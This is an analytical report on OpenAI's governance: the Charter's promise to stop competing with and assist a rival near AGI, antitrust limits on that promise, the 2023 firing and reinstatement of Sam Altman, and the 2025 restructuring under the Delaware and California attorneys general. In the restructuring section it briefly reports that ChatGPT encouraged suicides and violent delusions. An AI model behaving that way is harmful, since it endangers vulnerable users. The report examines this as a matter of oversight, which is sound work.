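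The broader reading better fits the states' aims, but the narrow one fits California's text at least as well. Delaware's stronger wording comes from its own announcement, so it is better evidence of how an enforcer understands the deal than of what OpenAI agreed to. The group Not For Private Gain thinks only the certificate of incorporation could make the promise binding, but still wrote that OpenAI had "re-committed" to the promise. That requirement may be too strict, because a company can also bind itself in an agreement with a state.

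Even if the broader reading is right, the promise would be hard to enforce. California's attorney general could take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum applies only to its parties, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help could not sue under it. A judge would have to decide whether OpenAI had used a principle that states only what a typical trigger "might be". OpenAI could also try to rewrite the clause. It must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate, but that requirement does not mention the Charter.

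A different term of the agreements may support a better legal argument. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI placed the stop-and-assist clause under the Charter's heading "Long-term safety," which suggests that whether to keep racing a rival is a safety issue. If it is, the directors could not refuse merely because stopping would destroy the shares' value. They could still refuse if they believed that OpenAI would build AGI more safely than the rival. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026, OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security," so outsiders don't know whether it accepts that the rule covers this decision.

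### Whether competition law would allow it

Even if OpenAI wanted to keep its promise, antitrust (competition) law might prevent it from doing so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two leading AI companies agreed that one of them would stop building advanced models, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more.

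Stopping alone is legally safer for OpenAI than stopping and assisting a rival. Section 1 covers only agreements, and a company that stops on its own may be acting unilaterally. The Charter's "case-by-case agreements" to stop and assist, however, could count as agreements to restrict output, and Felstead lists output restrictions among the antitrust concerns that cooperation between AI companies can raise.

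Good intentions are a weak defense under antitrust law. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a case in which engineers told the US Supreme Court that competing on price was unsafe. The court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws. Brundage and colleagues add that competitors may still work together in ways that benefit consumers. OpenAI could argue that its deal would prevent a catastrophe, not just protect the quality of a service, but the court would have to accept a forecast about a technology that did not yet exist.

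Hua and Belfield examined the clause under European Union law, which also applies to US companies with customers in the EU. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and companies that breach it can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Private claims can cost more than the fine. But Article 101 exempts some agreements whose benefits make up for the harm to competition, and Hua and Belfield thought companies could structure this kind of cooperation so that it raised no serious concerns. They also cautioned that an agreement that complies with Article 101 might still conflict with other rules, such as those on mergers.

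Competition law therefore makes some ways of keeping the promise harder, but it does not void the promise. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing and publish its safety research for everyone, or it could ask regulators to approve a deal in advance. Approval would be slow and the suggested trigger leaves only about two years, so OpenAI would have to prepare well before any rival met the conditions. US companies also have less official guidance than before, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. Felstead reports that Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are lawful, and he proposes new legislation and guidance to settle this.

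### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, 2026, lists five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop and assist is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work."

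That passage is broader than the stop-and-assist clause in that OpenAI might pause even if no rival were ahead. But it specifies no event that would trigger a pause, and OpenAI would collaborate with other developers without agreeing to stop competing with them.

Several news outlets wrongly treated the new principles as a replacement for the Charter. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) included a heading that said OpenAI "will no longer step aside." ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reported that the sentence containing the promise "has been removed entirely from the 2026 version." But the two documents are separate, and Altman did not mention or withdraw the Charter in his post. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise in it, and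 the page still contains it.

The outlets were right, though, that OpenAI had changed its emphasis. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles," and listed Altman's. The Charter page still presents its contents as the principles OpenAI uses. The company therefore has two sets of principles, and only the older set includes the promise to assist a rival. If OpenAI no longer intends to keep that promise, Altman's principles require it to explain the change, because he pledged that the company would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change."

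Altman's emphasis on spreading power also suggests why OpenAI might have lost enthusiasm for the idea. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly, so that no one has the ring. Handing OpenAI's researchers and computers to the leading rival would bring that rival closer to holding such power alone. The Charter contains the same tension, because in it OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power." OpenAI treated a race as the greater danger in the 2018 clause, but gave more weight to the danger of a monopoly in its 2026 principles. This change of view is defensible, but OpenAI has not acknowledged it as a change of view.

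In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another way to slow a race. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) calls for an international organization that could coordinate the leading developers and slow them down when necessary. All developers would then share the burden of stopping, whereas the Charter's promise places it entirely on OpenAI. But OpenAI can carry out its promise without waiting for governments to agree.

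### Whether a rival has already met the conditions

The argument that the promise already applies starts from OpenAI's own forecasts. Not For Private Gain cites an August 2026 interview with Time in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have a system he was willing to call AGI, at least internally, by the end of the year. If OpenAI is only months away, its closest competitors probably have a better-than-even chance of getting there within two years, since leading developers hire from the same pool of researchers and tend to reproduce one another's advances quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that what he calls powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. Anthropic also presents itself as devoted to safety, so it is the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help.

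OpenAI's best reply comes from the same interview. If Altman expects OpenAI to have AGI within months, he presumably does not expect a rival to get there first. The forecast that makes the rival's chances look high also makes OpenAI look closer to AGI, as in the worked example. This reply works only if "before we do" compares the two companies' progress, and fails if the phrase means only that OpenAI has not yet built AGI.

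OpenAI could also reply that none of these forecasts concerns the Charter definition of AGI. A system that Altman would call AGI need not outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Amodei did not claim that powerful AI was more likely than not within two years. In OpenAI's more formal and more modest forecast, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028, about 21 months after their post, AI systems working alongside the company's researchers "may" do a significant fraction of its research. That could happen while machines still did far less than most of the world's paid work. This is a fair objection to treating the interview as proof, but it would be less convincing if OpenAI used a loose meaning of AGI to attract customers and investors and a strict one to judge its rivals.

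Another difficulty is that several developers might be close to AGI at once. OpenAI wrote the clause as though a single project would pull ahead, and it promised to stop competing only with "this project." If it helped Anthropic while Google and others carried on, the race would continue with one fewer competitor and perhaps a stronger leader that could be more cautious. Whether that made AGI safer would depend on the size of the lead, because the combined project would have time for testing if it were far ahead but would otherwise face nearly the same pressure as before.

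The evidence suggests that a rival meeting OpenAI's suggested two-year test is no longer a remote possibility, though it does not establish that any rival has met every condition. A board that took the promise seriously would by now be estimating its rivals' chances and deciding what to do if one of them qualified. OpenAI has given little sign of doing so. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) reported that Altman responded to strong competition by setting AGI aside for a time and pressing staff to compete harder. "We should be at the top of things like LM arena," he told them, referring to a public ranking of chatbots. This is weak evidence that he has abandoned the promise, because a rival can have a more popular chatbot without being close to AGI.

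OpenAI's leaders have more often endorsed the general idea than discussed the clause itself. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it" but to make sure that AGI goes well for the world. The group's September review cites testimony on safety oversight by two OpenAI directors, Zico Kolter and Bret Taylor, at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. It cites nothing from either of them about the clause. The group concluded that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regards the obligation. In November 2025, the group asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the promise. Ten months later, it repeated the request and also asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the promise.

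## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI has never publicly acted on its promise to assist a rival, but on November 17, 2023, its directors used their strongest power over management and fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later they agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Because these directors answered to a charitable mission and not to investors, the episode is the best evidence of what such a board can do when investors and staff oppose it.

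### A charity in control of a capped-profit company

OpenAI first relied on donations, which its directors soon judged too small for their plans. In 2019 they moved its staff and operations into a new for-profit company that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. It later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the company, while the nonprofit, employees and other investors held the rest.

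Investors and employees could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times, for example, someone who invested $10 million and whose share of the profits came to $3 billion would keep $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap determined who would get the excess if AGI produced enormous profits, but it did little to discourage the company from pursuing ordinary profits, because investors kept their full share up to the cap.

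The restraint had to come from the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company. The directors elected one another, so investors could not vote them out. Most were independent, and the independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's departure. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reproduces the notice to investors that put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that they could lose it.

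### The five days

On the morning of November 17, the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders made a majority. At noon, they told Altman he was being removed, on a video call that did not include Brockman.

In their public statement, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job. They gave no example and did not accuse him of releasing anything unsafe. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. He quit the same day. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

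Over the weekend, Microsoft, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission," according to a New York Times account cited by Fried and Reiter. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board told staff in a memo that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission."

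On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 from 700. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all OpenAI staff, and told the directors that "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI." Murati signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

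By Wednesday, November 22, the directors had given in and reinstated Altman. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo stayed, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left. Altman regained his board seat the following March. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### What the 2026 testimony changed

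Press reports in 2023 mostly described the removal as a clash between caution and commercial haste. When the participants testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026, they talked more about whether the board could believe what Altman told it.

Toner said that a "pattern of behavior," including problems with honesty, had led to the firing, rather than any single act. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati, who had wanted Altman back, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite," according to Khaleej Times' *In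 OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The dismissal was also less sudden than it had looked. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and at the board's request he had compiled a 52-page document on Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The board had far more material than its brief statement suggested.

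These complaints concern the mission indirectly, because directors cannot judge whether a product will benefit humanity if nobody tells them that the company is about to release it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board may fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. But a board elected by investors might also fire a chief executive who misled it, so the dismissal is not a clear example of directors choosing the mission over money. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust and not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that work. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what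 had happened worried her more than anything else.

Sutskever also confirmed that after firing Altman, the remaining directors met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "not excited" about the idea. The directors were therefore considering at least one way for OpenAI's work to continue without Altman, which makes the remark about destruction look less like a plan. A merger would also have resembled what OpenAI promised in the stop-and-assist clause, although there is no sign that the directors had the clause in mind.

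### Legal power and practical power

No court overturned the dismissal, and WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The directors could also have kept their seats. The board had four members after Altman and Brockman left, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority when Sutskever changed sides. Neither the staff nor Microsoft could vote to remove them.

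The remark about destruction was also legally defensible. A charity's directors may close a subsidiary that is defeating the charity's purpose, but only if they have reason to think that closing it would help. OpenAI's researchers would have continued similar work at Microsoft, whose directors have no duty to an AGI mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the staff letter only because she feared this outcome and expected Microsoft to care less about safety. Her account suggests that not every signature was a vote of confidence in Altman.

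Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reports that by November 18, the day after the firing, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a company to house the departing team. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. That is more than twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* quotes Nadella as saying that year, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

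Microsoft needed OpenAI as well. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had accepted "a massive dependency" on OpenAI. A collapse that scattered the researchers among competitors would have hurt Microsoft badly. Hiring them all would have limited the damage, and the directors had no comparable alternative to offer the staff.

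Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. GeekWire reported that Nadella opposed Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said his comments on candidates were suggestions that OpenAI could have ignored. OpenAI was legally free to ignore them, but its insiders had asked for his opinion while most of their colleagues were threatening to leave and work for him.

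### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter argue that directors on boards like OpenAI's may do too much, whereas critics of such boards usually expect them to do too little. These critics reason that the board depends on investors for money, on larger companies for computing power, and on founders and employees whose wealth is in the company's shares, so it gradually puts profit first. Fried and Reiter accept that this can also happen.

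Fried and Reiter call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians," meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. Investors cannot replace them, and a company cannot reward them for success because a goal such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure. As a result, nothing corrects guardians who misjudge what the mission requires or how others will respond. Fried and Reiter fear "double trouble," in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

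Their precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and kept control of finances and operations, but agreed to an 11-seat board with nine independent directors who chose their own successors. This board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say, for example, that their objections in 2008 saved a factory in Vermont.

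In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided not to renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. They objected to sales in the West Bank and other territory that Israel has controlled since 1967, and Israeli law barred the licensee from selling in Israel while refusing to sell there. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in the US and Israel. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed term limits that forced out the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

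Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati later founded competing companies. OpenAI, they write, "may well have been rendered less safe." They doubt that directors answerable to people with money at risk would have caused either crisis. They expect few companies to install guardians whom investors cannot remove. In a summary of the paper, they add that any company that wants guardians will probably include a "kill switch," as Anthropic did when it let a large majority of stockholders end its trust. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would protect the public much, because competitors without guardians would take up the profitable projects those companies abandoned.

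The argument explains why an investor would want a kill switch, but little evidence supports it. Fried and Reiter find only two companies with guardians whom investors could not remove. They exclude Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk because the missions of the charitable bodies that control them depend on the companies' profits. They acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere and that the directors' real motives are unclear. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

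The cost to Unilever is also uncertain. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion soon after the announcement, but the company had published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but even more of the loss could have had other causes over that longer period.

Others draw the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that a subsidiary's mission is in danger when there are too few checks on the parent company's power. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board* (2026) reports that Ben Cohen, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, accused Magnum of destroying the social mission while claiming to enhance it. On this view, the guardians failed because Unilever could still give away the Israeli business, and a kill switch would have weakened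 them further.

Investors have also not insisted on a kill switch at OpenAI, which has raised money at rising valuations without one. Fried and Reiter's paper suggests that this is because OpenAI's origins as a charity make its guardians hard to discard, and because its present directors probably got their seats on the expectation that they would behave differently from their predecessors.

### Whether better preparation would have saved the decision

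Another explanation is that the directors had a defensible reason to fire Altman and handled it badly. Some of the strongest support for this comes from people who shared the directors' concerns. Sutskever still defended the firing in 2026, but he told the court that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and taken "legal advice that wasn't very good." Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted," and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart." Nadella, who had his own reasons to want Altman back, called the affair "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of what Altman had concealed.

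Fried and Reiter's explanation and this one both fit the outcome, since the board lost and Altman returned. Knowing why the directors' allies deserted them could show which is right. If Murati, Sutskever and Campbell had decided that the mission never justified removing Altman, the case that the directors were overzealous guardians would be stronger. Their testimony suggests they had not. Murati said that her problems with Altman continued after his return, and Campbell signed the letter to keep OpenAI from breaking up. If the board had shown senior staff its evidence, secured Murati's support and chosen a permanent successor in advance, it might have kept enough of them to make Microsoft's offer less dangerous.

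A better-prepared board might still have lost. Microsoft was preparing to take on the team within a day, and Nadella wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor, whatever the reason for the dismissal. Employees with valuable equity also had reason to resist anything that threatened the company's valuation. Fried and Reiter could also argue that directors who answered to investors would have had to consult Microsoft first and would have learned how it might react. But OpenAI's directors were free to consult Microsoft too, and boards elected by investors also rush decisions and take bad advice. The testimony therefore fits poor preparation better than a flaw specific to boards that guard a mission, though it cannot show that a well-prepared board would have won.

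## OpenAI's restructuring under two attorneys general

The investors who pressed for Altman's return in 2023 still had capped returns and no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. A year later, OpenAI proposed to give them ordinary shares and remove the business from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have sued to stop the plan. Instead, they negotiated with OpenAI, which in October 2025 was able to give investors ordinary shares and in return accepted written terms about the mission.

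### Why OpenAI wanted a new structure

OpenAI (2024) gave its reasons for restructuring in a post on December 27, 2024. It had raised $137 million in cash donations in its early years. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and by 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors would supply money on that scale but wanted conventional shares. It also complained, accurately, that its structure "does not allow the Board to directly consider the interests" of the people who would finance the mission. The structure was designed to impose that limit.

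OpenAI's existing deals added to the pressure. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest in its recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025), put the amount OpenAI might have had to repay at $26.6 billion.

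Critics doubted that the caps were the obstacle to raising money. Lovely quotes Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, who argued that a cap of 100 times an investor's money hardly limits fundraising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, could see why new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but not why OpenAI should lift the caps on money it had already received. His objection is good, but it applies less to Microsoft, which could block the restructuring and so had to be offered something.

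### The first plan and its opponents

Under the December 2024 plan, OpenAI's for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares in it, hire a staff and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been wealthy, but it would have had no more say over OpenAI's models than any other minority shareholder.

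OpenAI's December post names the mission as the new company's public benefit, so Not For Private Gain was mistaken when it later said that OpenAI had not committed to giving the company the same mission. But the company's directors would only have had to balance the mission against profit, and the states' authority over charities would no longer have covered the people who decided what to release.

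Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on October 9, 2024, before OpenAI published the plan. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) reported that she had written to OpenAI's lawyers for more information after reading reports of a conversion. Her office later hired a New York law firm and the financial adviser Moelis & Company.

Opponents of the plan outside government wanted different things. One group, Not For Private Gain, wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. In its open letter of April 2025, it argued that nonprofit control was part of OpenAI's charitable purpose, so giving it up would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers.

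EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent organization. The coalition cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. In its May letter, OpenAI responded to a similar argument by saying that the health care cases rested on statutes written for health facilities.

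Both remedies had weaknesses. An independent charity would not answer to OpenAI's management, but it could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. A nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could stop the release, but its directors would be close to the business and might not want to.

### The reversal and OpenAI's defense

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, credited talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI would still remove the profit caps, which Altman told employees "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort," but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

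Competition is a weak reason for removing the cap on investors' returns. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors will never reach the cap and lose nothing by keeping it. Lovely concluded that investors must have begun to see a real chance of reaching it.

A week after the announcement, the group Not For Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation gave them one. Even when a nonprofit appoints every director of a company, the law can still require those directors to weigh shareholders' returns in each decision.

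OpenAI set out its full defense on May 15, in a letter from its outside lawyers to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. They were responding to the San Francisco Foundation's petition, which had accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets, and they made four main arguments:

- The change was "not a sale or a conversion." The nonprofit would appoint all of the new company's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission.
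- OpenAI had diverted nothing. The charity's main assets were its financial interests in the business. It had received part of them in 2019 in exchange for other assets, at a price based on an independent valuation.
- OpenAI needed capital to keep up with its rivals. Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion.
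- Charities may lawfully own businesses that make other people money. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, controls the company that develops the Firefox browser and earns revenue from commercial partners.

The first argument was a fair reply to a petition written against the December plan, which OpenAI had by then dropped. The second depended on the price, since a charity that swaps its claim for a less valuable one loses assets even if it still owns shares. Mozilla is an imperfect comparison because its foundation owns the whole company, so there are no outside shareholders whose interests compete with the mission.

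The letter was least convincing on the duty to the mission. OpenAI's lawyers praised the old arrangement, in which investors had accepted that profit was "always subordinated to the social mission." A few pages later, they said the new company's directors would balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other affected people. They did not explain why the mission would be as safe under the new rule as under the old one.

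The negotiations grew tenser that autumn. After reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions, Jennings and Bonta told OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it. They treated the mission as a duty that covered products already on sale, before any AGI existed. OpenAI also had leverage. Lovely cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, though Altman said he had assured Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave. The first term of the agreement with California keeps both headquarters in the state.

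### What the nonprofit gave up and received

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All of them now own ordinary stock with uncapped returns. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI's post on the partnership (2025). Microsoft had invested $11.6 billion by then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

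The Foundation did much better than it would have under the first plan. In January 2025, reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. But the Foundation gave up its right under the old structure to all profit above the caps.

The table below gives a rough estimate of what the exchange was worth. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps would have let investors take about $272 billion in total. The table assumes that investors would have received the first $272 billion of profit and the nonprofit everything after that. It ignores the nonprofit's small ordinary stake (reportedly about 2% in 2023) and any shares OpenAI issues in the future.

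| Total profits paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation gains if OpenAI is a moderate success and loses heavily if it is an enormous one. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation, which covered everyone's claims including the nonprofit's, gives some idea of which to expect. If investors could never collect more than $272 billion, the nonprofit's claim was worth at least $228 billion, well above the $130 billion it received. Mowshowitz used a broader argument to estimate the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and possibly more than $500 billion.

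OpenAI can fairly respond to this arithmetic that Levine made his estimate about a year before the restructuring, and that money it raised later would have added to what investors could collect. The $500 billion price also reflected investors' expectation that OpenAI would remove the caps, so the nonprofit's old claim might have been worth less in a company that kept them. Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps that applied just before the restructuring. The restructuring also lets the Foundation raise money from its shares before AGI arrives, a practical benefit that Taylor emphasized. The Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience," meaning protection against AI's risks.

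The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and the payout grows with the price. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Lovely cites a report in The Information that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion.

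Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. The group describes a target that the company can hit at any point within 15 years, whereas OpenAI says the price is measured when the warrant expires. If OpenAI is right, the concern is less serious, because delaying one model by six months would probably make little difference to the payout. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a more immediate reason to prefer speed, because their value could fall on the day its directors halt a release.

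### Control of OpenAI Group's board

California's agreement is a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025. Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, with largely the same conditions.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or create new stock that carries a vote on directors, except for some stock issued in acquisitions.

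Shareholders other than the Foundation have a limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's certificate allows directors to be dismissed by two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes is therefore difficult, but it would become easier if new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake.

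The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, whether to relinquish the Class N shares "is in the control of the NFP Board," meaning the Foundation's board. The directors would still have to justify the decision under charity law and notify the state of a change of control, but they would not need the state's permission.

The text on the mission has a similar gap. The nonprofit's existing mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization," which fixes it only on the day of the restructuring. The notice requirement covers changes to OpenAI Group's mission but does not mention the Foundation's. Because the two missions must be identical, a change to the Foundation's purpose should lead to a change in the company's certificate, which would trigger notice. Charity law also limits how far a nonprofit may depart from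 its original purpose. Both rules help protect the mission, but the states could have closed the gap with one more sentence.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was also a director of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation's board had used its power to dismiss the company's directors, most of those dismissed would have been its own members. The agreements require that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

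OpenAI says that shared directors keep the mission and the business aligned and "avoid fragmented governance." The events of 2023 partly support this, since the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and would have benefited from better access to the company. But the states could have given the Foundation's directors that access without also making them responsible for the business, as they did for Kolter, who may attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer.

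If the shared directors put the company first, the Class N shares would mainly protect them from investors. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover. The group worries that voting rights designed to protect the mission could protect management instead.

Most of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides which relationships could do that. Lovely points out that Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whom OpenAI counts as independent, run businesses that are OpenAI's customers or could profit from its success.

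### The mission-only rule

On most subjects, OpenAI Group's directors follow the ordinary PBC rule and balance the mission against other interests. The agreements make one exception, for "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise." On these issues, the certificate must require the directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest."

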